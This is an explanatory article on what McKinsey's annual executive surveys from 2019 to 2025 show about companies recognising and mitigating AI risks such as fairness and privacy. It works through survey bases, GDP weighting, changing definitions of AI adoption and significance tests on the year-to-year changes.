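# What executive surveys show about companies' attention to AI risks such as fairness and privacy

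## What the surveys ask and what their percentages mean

In June 2020 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 2,395 people at companies around the world about artificial intelligence. It asked the 1,151 who said their company used AI in at least one part of the business which AI risks their company considered relevant and which it was working to reduce. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020) reports that, for "equity and fairness", 24 percent said their company considered the risk relevant and 14 percent said it was working to reduce it.

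An executive survey is a questionnaire that managers answer on behalf of their company. McKinsey has run one on AI since 2017, and other consultancies publish their own. These surveys put similar questions, year after year, to people inside companies in dozens of countries, which provides data that is hard to get any other way. Their percentages are easy to misread, because a figure such as "24 percent" describes the answers of 1,151 people who work at companies, not the companies themselves.

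### Two questions

McKinsey's 2020 chart lists ten risks, from cybersecurity to political stability, and gives two sets of percentages, headed "risks that organizations consider relevant" and "risks that organizations are working to mitigate". McKinsey printed these headings but not the questions respondents saw, so we have to rely on the headings. A relevant risk is one that a respondent puts under the first heading, and a mitigated risk is one that a respondent puts under the second. The mitigation gap is the first percentage minus the second. For fairness in 2020, it was 24 minus 14, or 10 percentage points.

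Neither heading comes with a definition. A respondent might call a risk "relevant" because the board has discussed it, because the company's AI could plausibly cause it, because a regulator has asked about it, or because the respondent personally thinks it matters. These criteria can give different answers. A factory that uses AI only to predict when its machines will break down makes no automated decisions about people, so a manager there could reasonably leave fairness off the list. Roger Burkhardt, a McKinsey partner who commented on the 2020 results, accepted that some risks, such as physical safety, concern only particular industries, but held that fairness should be on the list for organisations in any industry. If the manager is right, a low figure for fairness partly reflects what companies use AI for, whereas if Burkhardt is right, it reflects an oversight.

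"Working to mitigate" is looser still, because McKinsey sets no minimum effort. A company with one paragraph on bias in its code of conduct can count as a yes, and so can a company whose engineers test every model before launch. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021) gives an idea of the range, since that year the firm also asked about specific practices. Its list includes:

- checking for skewed data as it comes in;
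- scanning training data for groups with too few examples;
- testing whether a model's results change when a protected characteristic (sex or race, say) changes;
- having a person check the model for bias as part of putting it into use;
- writing down the model's known problems.

Any of these, or none of them, could lie behind a yes to the broader question.

The share of respondents whose companies recognise the fairness risk but do not act on it could be anywhere from 10 to 24 percent. McKinsey does not state whether respondents could report mitigating the risk without also calling it relevant. If they could not, the share is 10 percent, the difference between the 24 percent who called the risk relevant and the 14 percent who reported mitigating it. If some of the 14 percent were not among the 24 percent, the share is higher.

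A company may leave an AI risk unaddressed on purpose. When McKinsey asked in 2021 why companies had not addressed relevant risks, the reasons included limited capacity, uncertainty about how exposed the company was, and a wish to wait for clearer regulation. Some respondents said their company had formally assessed the matter and found that mitigation would cost more than an incident.

### Fairness and privacy as survey categories

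McKinsey explains its fairness category only by example, as "unwanted bias in AI-driven decisions". The category covers bias and discrimination wherever AI makes or shapes a decision about people. For example, among loan applicants who would in fact repay, a bank's model might turn down 5 percent of one ethnic group and 15 percent of another. This can happen even if the model is never given anyone's ethnicity, since postcode and job history can carry much of the same information, and the model's overall accuracy may still look good. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, also illustrates its definition of fairness with a bank, which compares approval and error rates across demographic groups and corrects the model before using it.

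The 2020 report does not explain "personal/individual privacy." The category covers harm to people through the use or exposure of their personal data. Stanford HAI's fuller description includes confidentiality, anonymity, informed consent, and people's control over their data from collection through training to reuse. A typical business case is a messaging company that trains a language model on messages its users wrote to their friends. No one has stolen the data, and the company may hold it lawfully, but the users never agreed to this use, and the model may repeat some of their words to strangers.

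Real incidents can fall into several of these categories at once. The bank's lopsided model is a fairness problem, but it is also a regulatory compliance problem wherever the law forbids discrimination in lending, and a reputational one if a newspaper reports it. A leak of training data involves privacy, cybersecurity and compliance. Respondents can choose several risks, but a manager who counts the loan model only under "regulatory compliance" lowers the fairness figure without caring any less about the applicants.

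### Who asks and who answers

Executive surveys can include people who are not executives. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the latest wave of McKinsey's annual survey, breaks down by rank the respondents who use AI in their own jobs. It counts 654 people at the very top of their companies, 424 other executives and senior managers, 217 middle managers and 195 "individual contributors", who generally manage nobody. The last group makes up about one in eight of these respondents. Each respondent answers for a whole company, and the survey does not weight answers by rank.

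McKinsey's AI survey is one of its Global Surveys, which draw respondents from a standing pool of volunteers. During the pandemic, McKinsey said the pool had 33,000 people. Volunteers apply to join, then answer online in English, typically for no more than 20 minutes, according to McKinsey's sign-up page. In return they get an early look at findings and invitations to closed webcasts and a private LinkedIn group. They do not have to name their employer. The research company Savanta administers the recruitment questionnaire, according to a McKinsey privacy notice (2026).

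These arrangements are common, but they limit what the answers can show. Without the employer's name, nobody can check an answer against the company's records or rule out that two respondents work for the same firm. People who volunteer for surveys on management trends may also differ from managers who would not, and they may describe their employers too favorably.

McKinsey also runs a more specialised survey, the AI Trust Maturity Survey, with Stanford's AI Index, the project behind the report quoted above. It covers responsible AI, the policies and practices intended to keep AI safe, fair, private and accountable. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the first wave drew more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, in roles including legal, data, engineering, risk and finance. The second wave collected answers from about 500 organisations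 between December 2025 and January 2026. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes these respondents as directly responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. The sample has no respondents from China. A head of AI governance presumably knows more about a company's controls than a sales director does, so the two surveys' results can differ simply because different people answered.

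The specialist survey uses the same pair of questions but labels them slightly differently, as "considered relevant" and "actively mitigated". McKinsey describes the leading risks in the second wave as "highly relevant", while Stanford HAI charts the same percentages as "considered relevant", although a risk can be relevant without being highly relevant. McKinsey also dates the two waves 2025 and 2026, while Stanford HAI dates them 2024 and 2025.

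Other consultancies have their own survey series, such as Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Some research papers take a similar approach. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) combines a company survey with a maturity model, a scale for how developed a company's practices are. It draws on frameworks from the consultancy PwC for two of the model's dimensions, governance and leadership and culture. Consultancies also sell advice on the problems they measure. Stanford HAI notes that much of the data about AI comes from "organizations with a stake in the technology's success".

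### How the figures reach policymakers

The *AI Index* is a yearly Stanford HAI report that collects data on AI from many outside sources. Its website lists policymakers first among its intended audiences, ahead of researchers, journalists and executives.

McKinsey published its 2020 results in November of that year. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) redrew both of McKinsey's risk charts in its chapter on the economy. It also listed fairness and privacy among the chapter's highlights, noting that fairness received "comparatively little attention from companies". The AI policy website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, hosts a copy of the chapter. A few years later the AI Index was running a survey with McKinsey. Stanford HAI, which publishes the report, now writes that governments around the world rely on it.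 The copy on the OECD site shows that officials could easily find the fairness figure, but not that the figure changed a policy.

The AI Index gives the sample as 2,395 people and labels the risk charts "% of respondents", but its section on corporate activity never mentions that only the 1,151 people at companies using AI answered the risk questions. So 24 percent means about 276 people, not the 575 or so that a reader of that section would naturally assume.

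### Reading the percentages

The base is the group that counts as 100 percent. In the opening example, it is the 1,151 respondents at AI adopters, the companies McKinsey counts as using AI. The same 276 people would be about 12 percent of everyone who took the survey. McKinsey also omits from the chart respondents who answered "don't know/not applicable". If they remain in the base, as the stated total suggests, a manager who didn't know counts the same as one whose company had considered the risk and dismissed it.

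The base can also change while the risk questions stay the same, because McKinsey has redefined an AI adopter several times. In 2018 and 2019 it meant a company that had embedded at least one AI capability in its processes or products. From 2020 it meant one that had adopted AI in at least one business function, such as marketing. By 2025 it meant one that regularly used AI in at least one function. Tinkoff and colleagues sometimes recalculate answers from AI adopters as shares of the full sample. If 40 percent of adopters say yes and half of all respondents work at adopters, the recalculated figure is 20 percent.

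McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP to adjust for differences in response rates. Suppose 100 people reply from each of two countries, one with an economy three times the size of the other's, and 30 percent say yes in the larger country and 10 percent in the smaller. The plain average is 20 percent, while the weighted figure is 25 percent. This weighting corrects the mix of countries, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative group of managers replying within each country.

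Changes between years are in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 10 to 15 percent is an increase of 5 percentage points, or 50 percent, and headlines often use the larger number.

Whether such a change means that companies behaved differently depends partly on who answered each time. The annual McKinsey survey is a repeated cross-section, which means it surveys a new sample every year. If 30 in 100 respondents call a risk relevant one year and 25 in 100 the next, some companies may have changed their view, or the second hundred may just be different people. With a panel in the statistical sense, researchers survey the same respondents again and can tell these explanations apart. (McKinsey's "Global Survey Panel" is a recruitment pool, not a panel in this sense.) A repeated cross-section can still include some of the same people. Tinkoff and colleagues found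 552 people who had answered in both 2025 and 2026, and report that their answers matched those of the whole sample. They made that check alongside their figures on staff cuts. Because it followed people, who can change jobs between surveys, it was not quite a panel of companies.

Survey percentages also vary by chance, depending on who happens to be in the sample. A change is statistically significant when it is larger than chance would normally produce. In a random sample of 1,151 people, a result of 24 percent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, and a difference between two samples of that size needs to reach roughly 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. When McKinsey calls a figure "flat", it means the change was not statistically significant, so a "flat" risk may still have moved by a point or two on the chart.

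Margins of error widen quickly as groups get smaller. McKinsey often reports separately on "high performers", companies that attribute a set share of their profit to AI, and in 2026 only 92 respondents came from such companies. A figure of 50 percent for that group could be off by about 10 points in either direction. All these margins assume a random sample, but the respondents are volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger, and nobody can calculate how much larger from the published figures.

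## The 2019 and 2020 surveys

McKinsey first asked about AI risks in 2019 and repeated the questions in June 2020. Between the two surveys, the share of respondents whose companies considered privacy a relevant risk fell by 6 percentage points, and the share for fairness fell by 2. Only the privacy drop is too large to be easily explained by chance, but McKinsey did not survey the same kind of company both times.

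### The 2019 survey

The 2019 survey ran online in the spring and drew 2,360 respondents. McKinsey published the results that November in its *Global AI Survey*. It asked the risk questions of the 1,872 respondents whose companies had at least piloted AI. They made up 79 percent of the sample, which is consistent with *The McKinsey 2019 AI Survey* (2020), a blog post reporting that nearly 80 percent of respondents worked at companies using AI in some capacity. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) describes the same group as people at companies that had adopted AI, but only 58 percent of the full sample, roughly 1,370 people, worked at companies that met McKinsey's definition of an adopter. The other 500 or so people in the group worked at companies still trying the technology out.

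Of ten AI risks, only cybersecurity (62 percent) and regulatory compliance (50 percent) were considered relevant by at least half of respondents. Privacy ranked third at 45 percent and fairness seventh at 26 percent. For every risk, fewer respondents said their company was mitigating it than said it was relevant. Thirty percent reported mitigating privacy risks, and 13 percent fairness risks. Forty-one percent said their company comprehensively identified and prioritised its AI risks. The most commonly reported mitigation method was internal review of AI models.

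McKinsey also asked about particular privacy controls. Outside the high-performing companies, 68 percent of respondents said their company adopted and enforced a privacy policy across the whole enterprise, and 59 percent said it used technology to restrict access to sensitive data. If McKinsey asked everyone about these controls, many companies protected data but their managers did not think of this as mitigating an AI risk. If it asked only people who had reported mitigating the privacy risk, about a third of those respondents worked at companies without an enforced enterprise-wide privacy policy. In either case, the 30 percent is a poor measure of how well companies protected people's data.

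### The 2020 survey

The 2020 questionnaire was online from 9 to 19 June and drew 2,395 participants. The 1,151 who worked at organizations that had adopted AI were shown the risk questions. They made up 48 percent of the sample, the adoption figure that the technology news site VentureBeat printed. McKinsey gives 50 percent because it weights answers by national GDP.

The table gives the percentages from McKinsey's chart of risks, along with the mitigation gap for each year.

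| Risk | Relevant 2019 | Relevant 2020 | Mitigated 2019 | Mitigated 2020 | Gap 2019 | Gap 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 62 | 62 | 48 | 51 | 14 | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 50 | 48 | 35 | 38 | 15 | 10 |
| Personal/individual privacy | 45 | 39 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Explainability | 39 | 41 | 19 | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| Organisational reputation | 34 | 31 | 19 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
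| Workforce/labour displacement | 35 | 31 | 17 | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| Equity and fairness | 26 | 24 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| Physical safety | 16 | 19 | 11 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| National security | 9 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Political stability | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Other publications confirm the figures for privacy and fairness. Stanford HAI had already published the same 2019 mitigation shares for cybersecurity, compliance, privacy, explainability and fairness. VentureBeat also reported 26 and 24 percent for fairness as a relevant risk, and an average rise in mitigation of 3 percentage points across the ten risks, which matches the average calculated from the table.

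Two details are less certain. For explainability, the text of McKinsey's 2019 report gives 21 percent mitigating the risk, while the 2020 chart gives 19. The AI Index's chart of the mitigation figures lists workforce displacement above reputation, though it otherwise ranks the risks from highest to lowest in 2020, so the figures for those two risks may be swapped.

In both surveys, fairness ranked seventh of the ten risks for relevance. For mitigation, it fell from seventh in 2019 to eighth in 2020, because physical safety overtook it. Privacy fell from third to fourth for relevance, behind explainability, and stayed third for mitigation.

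The gap between relevance and mitigation narrowed from 15 points to 9 for privacy, but only because fewer people called the risk relevant. The share reporting mitigation did not change, and privacy was the only one of the ten risks for which it did not rise. For fairness, the gap narrowed from 13 points to 10. Lower relevance accounted for two of those three points and higher mitigation for one.

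### Testing the changes in privacy and fairness

A two-proportion test compares the difference between two percentages with the difference that chance would typically produce between two random samples of those sizes. It starts from the assumption that nothing really changed, and pools both years to estimate the share they have in common. For privacy as a relevant risk the steps are:

- pooled share: (0.45 × 1,872 + 0.39 × 1,151) ÷ 3,023 = 0.427
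- standard error (the typical size of a chance difference): √[0.427 × 0.573 × (1/1,872 + 1/1,151)] = 0.0185, or 1.85 percentage points
- z (the observed difference, counted in standard errors): 6 ÷ 1.85 = 3.2

By convention, a z-score above 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a change that large, in either direction, only 5 percent of the time. Chance would produce a z-score of 3.2 or more about once in 800 tries. For fairness, the z-score is 1.2 for the fall in relevance and 0.8 for the rise in mitigation. Chance would produce a change at least as large as the 2-point fall in relevance, in either direction, about one time in five.

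These figures count every respondent equally, but McKinsey weights responses by GDP. If a modest number of respondents from large economies carry much of the weight, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of respondents. McKinsey does not publish its weights, so the effective sizes are unknown, but halving both samples, to 936 and about 576, is a reasonable allowance. This multiplies every standard error by √2, or about 1.41, and divides every z by the same factor.

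| Answer | 2019 to 2020 | z, full samples | z, halved samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, relevant | 45 to 39 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Privacy, mitigated | 30 to 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairness, relevant | 26 to 24 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Fairness, mitigated | 13 to 14 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| National security, relevant | 9 to 15 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Physical safety, relevant | 16 to 19 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Political stability, relevant | 7 to 9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

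The fall in attention to privacy is still statistically significant when the effective samples are half the number of respondents. It would stop being significant only if they shrank to about 37 percent of that number. Neither change in attention to fairness is significant, even with the full samples.

That result is a little uncertain, for two reasons. McKinsey reports whole numbers, so the unrounded fall could be as small as 5 points (44.5 to 39.5), and with halved samples a 5-point fall gives a z of 1.9, just below the 5 percent significance threshold. Also, ten risks and two questions make twenty comparisons, of which about one would look significant at that level even if nothing had changed. A z of 3.2 passes a threshold corrected for twenty comparisons (about 3.0), but a z of 2.3 does not.

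The fairness result is weak evidence either way. With samples this size, a change in the share of respondents citing fairness as a relevant risk had to reach about 3 percentage points to be detectable, or 4.5 points if the samples were half as large. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 1.

McKinsey wrote that national security was the only risk that more respondents called relevant in 2020. The AI Index, using the same numbers, also reported a rise for political stability. Political stability rose from 7 to 9 percent, but physical safety also rose by 3 points and explainability by 2. Of these four risks, only national security, up 6 points, clears the test's threshold once the samples are halved, so McKinsey's version is the better summary.

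On the full samples, the test statistics for physical safety and political stability are both just above 1.96, but McKinsey described both risks as flat. Either the unrounded changes were smaller than the printed ones or McKinsey's test allowed for more uncertainty than the simple formula does, which is a reason to prefer the halved column.

### A different group of companies

McKinsey changed its definition of an adopter between the two surveys, according to its *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), so they sampled different populations, whereas the test assumes they sampled the same one. In 2019 McKinsey asked respondents about nine AI capabilities and counted a company as an adopter if it had embedded any of them. Under that definition, 58 percent of respondents worked at adopters, compared with 50 percent under the 2020 definition.

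People may say yes to a list of named technologies when they would say no to a general question about AI. In 2019, one of the capabilities respondents reported most often was robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office tasks by following set steps. A manager whose company used only that could have counted as an adopter in 2019, then honestly answered in 2020 that the company had not adopted AI. The 8-point drop is therefore not evidence that companies were giving up AI. McKinsey noted the change of question in a footnote in 2020, but still wrote in 2022 that adoption had "peaked higher in 2019". McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* plots the years from 2017 to 2025 as a single line, with the definitions underneath.

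On the risk questions, the difference between the 2019 and 2020 groups is larger than the adoption figures suggest, because the 2019 group also included companies that had only piloted AI. McKinsey's 2020 risk chart shows bars for both years, but the note under it gives only one base, the 1,151 respondents at companies that had adopted AI. A reader would naturally assume that the 2019 bars also describe adopters.

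About 27 percent of the 2019 risk group worked at companies that had piloted AI without adopting it. If the change of group alone caused the fall in privacy, adopters' views did not change, and 39 percent of them called privacy relevant in 2019 as well. For the overall 2019 figure to reach 45 percent, about 61 percent of the people at pilot-stage companies would have had to call it relevant.

Leaving pilot-stage companies out of the 2020 figure could have lowered it, since a company might still be at that stage because someone had objected on privacy grounds. But the rest of the 2019 survey suggests the opposite. In that survey, 80 percent of respondents at high-performing companies, which used AI most heavily, called privacy a relevant risk, against less than half of those at other companies. If recognition of the risk grows with use, leaving out the pilot-stage companies should have raised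 the 2020 figure, and the real fall among adopters was more than 6 points.

The regional mix of respondents who answered the risk questions also changed. In 2019, about six in ten respondents in most regions worked at adopters. In 2020, respondents at companies based in Latin America and other developing countries were much less likely than others to report adoption, so fewer of them reached the risk questions. McKinsey does not publish a regional comparison of the 2019 and 2020 risk answers, and it does not explain the fall in the privacy figures.

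### How the AI Index read the results

In 2021, the AI Index noted that companies paid little attention to fairness. It also reported that fewer companies saw privacy as a relevant risk than in 2019, and that the share working to mitigate it had not changed.

The sentence about fairness describes the level of attention in 2020, when 24 percent of respondents called fairness relevant and 39 percent of the same respondents called privacy relevant. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it does not depend on the comparison with 2019, so the change in the group of companies does not affect it. The change in the group does matter for the sentence about privacy, which describes a change since 2019. The AI Index warned beside its adoption figures that McKinsey had asked about adoption differently in 2019, but it did not repeat the warning beside the risk figures, where it applies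 just as much.

Privacy was among the four risks that respondents most often called relevant, and more than twice as many reported mitigating it as reported mitigating fairness. Readers who skim the passage may also miss this difference and conclude that companies neglected the two risks equally.

Stanford HAI's *State of AI in 10 Charts* (2021), a web summary of the same report, covers the risk charts in one sentence, about companies' limited attention to equity and fairness. That was a sound choice for a summary, since the fairness claim is better supported than the privacy one, but its readers would not learn that the survey results on privacy had changed.

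### Burkhardt's surprise

Roger Burkhardt, the McKinsey partner who thought fairness belonged on every organisation's list, called the 2020 risk results "concerning". He was particularly surprised that recognition and mitigation of the fairness risk had barely improved, given the attention to racial bias and to cases such as age-targeted job advertisements on social media.

Public attention to racism was high when the survey opened, fifteen days after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd and with protests under way across the United States. But companies rarely revise their lists of AI risks within two weeks, so a survey that closed on 19 June could detect a change in managers' concerns but hardly any change in what their companies did. McKinsey reported a growing focus on fairness in its next survey, in 2021.

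Whether the low figure is surprising also depends on what the companies used AI for. The most common uses in 2020 were optimising service operations and adding AI-based features to products, each reported by 24 percent of respondents. Only 10 percent reported using AI to manage talent, which includes recruiting, and 7 percent to manage performance. These figures give some support to managers who leave fairness off the list because their company's AI makes no decisions about people. The support is limited, though, because 16 percent used AI to model risk and 14 percent to sort customers into segments. Segmentation can lead a company to show a job advertisement to young people and not to older people, which is Burkhardt's example, and the marketing department may not think of this as a decision about people.

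Burkhardt was more cheerful about explainability. He welcomed an increase in the recognition of that risk, and suggested that regulation could have driven some of the jump in mitigation, naming the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. The increase in recognition was 2 points, from 39 to 41 percent, which McKinsey's own report classes as flat. The rise in mitigation, from 19 to 25 percent, is solid: its z is 3.9, or 2.8 with halved samples. (Starting from the 21 percent in the 2019 text, the halved figure is 1.8 and the rise is no longer significant.)

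His explanation does not easily account for why mitigation of privacy risk did not change, since both laws are primarily privacy laws. Companies may have done their privacy work before the 2019 survey, as the European law took effect in May 2018, or they may have counted it as regulatory compliance, where mitigation rose by 3 points. The survey data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

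### High performers and fairness

In McKinsey's 2020 survey, respondents at high performers were 2.6 times as likely as others to say that their company was managing equity and fairness risks. McKinsey defined high performers that year as companies where AI accounted for at least 20 percent of 2019 earnings before interest and taxes, roughly their operating profit.

McKinsey gives the ratio but not the two percentages behind it, though they can be estimated. Its chart on investment during the pandemic counts 81 respondents at high performers and 949 at other companies. If the two groups together averaged the 14 percent in the risk chart, about 32 percent of the high performers and 12 percent of the others reported managing the fairness risk. Because 32 percent of 81 is only 26 people, sampling error alone means the true ratio could be anywhere between about 1.8 and 3.7, before any allowance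 for weighting. High performers were very probably ahead, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

It is less clear why high performers were ahead. McKinsey treats risk management as one of the things the most successful companies do well, and the other answers fit that view. At high performers, 42 percent of respondents said their company had a clear governance framework that covered every step of model development and managed AI-related risks, compared with 14 percent at other companies.

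Heavier use of AI would produce the same pattern. In the 2019 survey, which used its own definition of high performers, these companies averaged 11 uses of AI and the others about three. More than 80 percent of respondents at high performers had AI in marketing and sales, compared with a quarter elsewhere. A company with more models has more places where bias can arise and more reason to look for it. Each respondent also reported both the share of profit that came from AI and the company's work on AI risks. A manager inclined to think well of the company's AI programme would tend to score it highly on both, whether or not any engineer had tested a model for bias. If the estimate of 32 percent is about right, roughly two-thirds of respondents at the high performers did not report any work on fairness.

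## The same survey from 2021 to 2026

McKinsey ran its general AI survey seven more times between 2021 and 2026. The share of respondents who said their company was working to reduce fairness risks rose from 14 percent in 2020 to 21 percent in 2025, and the share for privacy rose from 30 to 38 percent. The surveys don't show whether companies also closed the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it, because McKinsey last published figures on both for AI as a whole in 2022.

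In 2023 and 2024, McKinsey asked about the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The table's base and risk columns cover AI as a whole, so they are blank for those surveys and wherever else McKinsey published no such figure. An asterisk marks an estimate based on figures McKinsey published only for separate groups of respondents.

| Wave | Dates | Participants | Base for risk questions | Fairness, relevant | Fairness, mitigated | Privacy, relevant | Privacy, mitigated |
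|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 May–29 June | 1,843 | 1,013 | 29* | 20* | 42* | 28* |
| 2022 | 3–27 May, 15–17 August | 1,492 | 744 | 30 | 17 | 40 | 28 |
| 2023 (generative AI) | April | 1,684 | | | | | |
| Early 2024 (generative AI) | 22 February–5 March | 1,363 | | | | | |
| Mid-2024 (generative AI) | July | 1,491 | | | | | |
| 2025 | 25 June–29 July | 1,993 | 1,753 | | 21 | | 38 |
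| 2026 | 4 May–8 June | 1,719 | 1,521 | | 19* | | 33* |

### 2021: fairness gains ground

McKinsey reported in 2021 that more respondents than the year before saw fairness as a relevant risk, and that more said their company was mitigating it. It did not give overall percentages, but its risk chart splits respondents by whether their company is headquartered in a developed economy or an emerging one, such as China, India or those in Latin America. The share calling fairness relevant rose from 24 to 30 percent in developed economies, and was 24 percent in emerging economies in 2021.

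Combining the two groups requires knowing how much each one counts, and the 2020 results supply that, because McKinsey published them both ways. In 2020, 41 percent of respondents in developed economies and 33 percent in emerging ones called privacy relevant, and the overall figure was 39. If emerging economies carry a fifth of the weight, the sum is 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 33 = 39.4, which fits. The same weights also reproduce the overall 2020 figures for cybersecurity and regulatory compliance. Applied to 2021, they give:

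- fairness, relevant: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 24 = 28.8
- privacy, relevant: 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 45 = 41.8
- privacy, mitigated: 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 30 = 28.4

For fairness mitigation, the figure was 21 percent in developed economies and somewhere in the teens in emerging ones, so about 20 percent overall.

Recognition of fairness as a risk rose by nearly 5 points, which was probably more than chance (z is about 2.5, or 1.8 if the effective samples are half the size of the real ones). The rise came a year after the protests that led Roger Burkhardt to expect more from the 2020 results. The timing is consistent with companies needing a year to react, but McKinsey did not ask respondents what had changed their minds.

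The overall privacy figures combine different trends in emerging and developed economies. In emerging economies, the share calling privacy relevant rose from 33 to 45 percent, and the share reporting mitigation rose from 24 to 30 percent. In developed economies, the share calling it relevant stayed at 41 percent, while the share reporting mitigation fell from 32 to 28 percent.

### Why companies leave relevant risks alone

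In the same survey, the most common reason respondents gave for leaving relevant risks unmitigated was that their company had limited capacity and had to prioritise where to spend effort.

At companies with lower returns from AI, 29 percent of respondents told McKinsey that their company was unclear how exposed it was to AI risks, making this the second most common answer. At high performers, 17 percent gave this reason. This casts doubt on the relevance figures as well as the mitigation ones, since a manager who doesn't know the company's exposure has little basis for judging whether fairness is a relevant risk. A manager at a lender, for example, may leave fairness off the list because nobody has compared the error rates of the lender's model across ethnic groups.

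McKinsey's two editions of the 2021 report differ on why respondents in emerging economies were not mitigating AI risks. In both, these respondents were more likely than others to be waiting for clearer regulation. In the PDF, McKinsey also reports that they more often knew from formal assessments that mitigation would cost more than an incident. In the interactive edition, McKinsey replaces that reason with a lack of support from company leaders. It notes that it updated some of the data in September 2022 but does not explain this change. The finding about cost is therefore the least reliable of the reported reasons.

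The 2021 survey also offers a rough check on what "working to mitigate" meant. McKinsey charted seven practices for measuring a model's bias and accuracy. Depending on the practice, 31 to 43 percent of respondents at high performers said their company followed it, compared with 19 to 30 percent of other respondents. The lower range starts close to the 20 percent or so who reported mitigating fairness risks, which suggests that many of those respondents' companies were doing some actual work. The comparison is loose because some of the practices, such as retraining a model when problems appear, are not specifically about bias. McKinsey also charted only the practices on which high performers were furthest ahead, so the chart exaggerates their general lead.

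### 2022: more recognition, little more action

The 2022 survey ran in two parts, in May and August, and only 744 of its 1,492 participants worked at companies that had adopted AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) charts McKinsey's overall risk figures. Thirty percent of respondents called fairness relevant and 17 percent reported mitigating it, while 40 percent called privacy relevant and 28 percent reported mitigating it.

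From 2020 to 2022, the gap between relevance and mitigation widened from 10 to 13 points for fairness and from 9 to 12 points for privacy. The fairness gap widened because relevance rose 6 points while mitigation rose 3. The rise in relevance is statistically significant (z = 2.9), though only just if the samples are halved as a precaution (z = 2.0). The rise in mitigation is not significant on either calculation (z = 1.8 and 1.3). Among the ten risks, only explainability had a wider gap than fairness in 2022.

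McKinsey called this picture "concerningly consistent", with no substantial increase in the mitigation of any AI risk since 2019 and little change in recognition. A year earlier it had welcomed the growing focus on fairness. The two assessments differ partly because they start from different years. The share calling fairness relevant rose from 26 percent in 2019 to 30 percent, a change with a z-score of 2.1, or 1.5 if the samples are halved. The rise is larger, and looks like progress, when measured from the low point of 2020.

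### 2023 and 2024: the question narrows to generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and McKinsey's next survey, in April 2023, asked about risks from generative AI. McKinsey ran the survey twice in 2024. The first wave had 1,363 participants, according to McKinsey's *Gen AI casts a wider net*, and the second, in July, had 1,491.

The survey's list of risks also changed. Inaccuracy, meaning wrong outputs such as invented facts, appeared in 2023, and intellectual property infringement was on the list by early 2024. A chatbot's errors can be harder to catch than those of a model that predicts machine breakdowns. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with what happened, but someone has to read the chatbot's output to notice an invented legal case, and the company may not learn of it until a customer complains.

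McKinsey's *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk* puts the share managing cybersecurity risks at 38 percent in 2023, "down from 51 percent last year". But the 2022 question was about the security of AI in general, and the 2023 question was about the security of generative AI. In 2023, 55 percent of respondents worked at companies that used AI and 33 percent at companies that regularly used generative AI. If McKinsey put the 2023 risk questions to all AI adopters, as it had in earlier waves, about four in ten of them worked at companies that did not regularly use generative AI. The share could therefore have fallen 13 points even if companies had kept every existing protection in place.

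The 2024 waves are easier to compare because both concern generative AI. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024), 65 percent of respondents worked at companies that regularly used generative AI, nearly double the share ten months earlier. McKinsey's *The state of AI*, which covers the July wave, found that more respondents than in early 2024 said their company was managing inaccuracy, cybersecurity and intellectual property risks. Fairness and privacy were not among the three increases it singled out.

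Companies that say they are managing inaccuracy might be doing little about it. In the July survey, about as many respondents said that staff checked a fifth or less of their company's AI-generated content before use as said that staff checked all of it, and a company in either group could report that it was working on inaccuracy.

### 2025: harms beside mitigation

McKinsey went back to AI as a whole in 2025. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), in *The state of AI in 2025*, report that respondents' companies were now acting on an average of four AI risks, compared with two in 2022. Much of that increase comes from the longer list. The 2022 chart has ten risks and the 2025 chart has fourteen, and adding up the percentages in each chart gives the average number of risks per respondent:

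- 2022, ten risks: 2.2
- 2025, all fourteen risks: about 3.7
- 2025, the original ten risks only: about 2.4

The other 1.3 comes from inaccuracy (54 percent), intellectual property (38), unauthorised or unintended actions by AI (28) and environmental impact (10). Some companies may have begun working on these only recently, while others may already have been doing so in 2022, when the survey didn't include them as options.

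Privacy still stands out, with the share mitigating it rising from 28 to 38 percent (z = 4.8, or 3.4 with halved samples). The share mitigating fairness risks rose from 17 to 21 percent (z = 2.3, or 1.6 with halved samples). Singla and colleagues named privacy, explainability, reputation and regulatory compliance, but not fairness, as risks on which mitigation had grown since 2022. The share mitigating physical safety risks fell from 15 to 8 percent.

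The share of respondents whose companies used AI rose from half in 2022 to 88 percent in 2025. Among those respondents, the share reporting work on fairness rose only from 17 to 21 percent. Among everyone surveyed, it roughly doubled, from about 8.5 to 18.5 percent.

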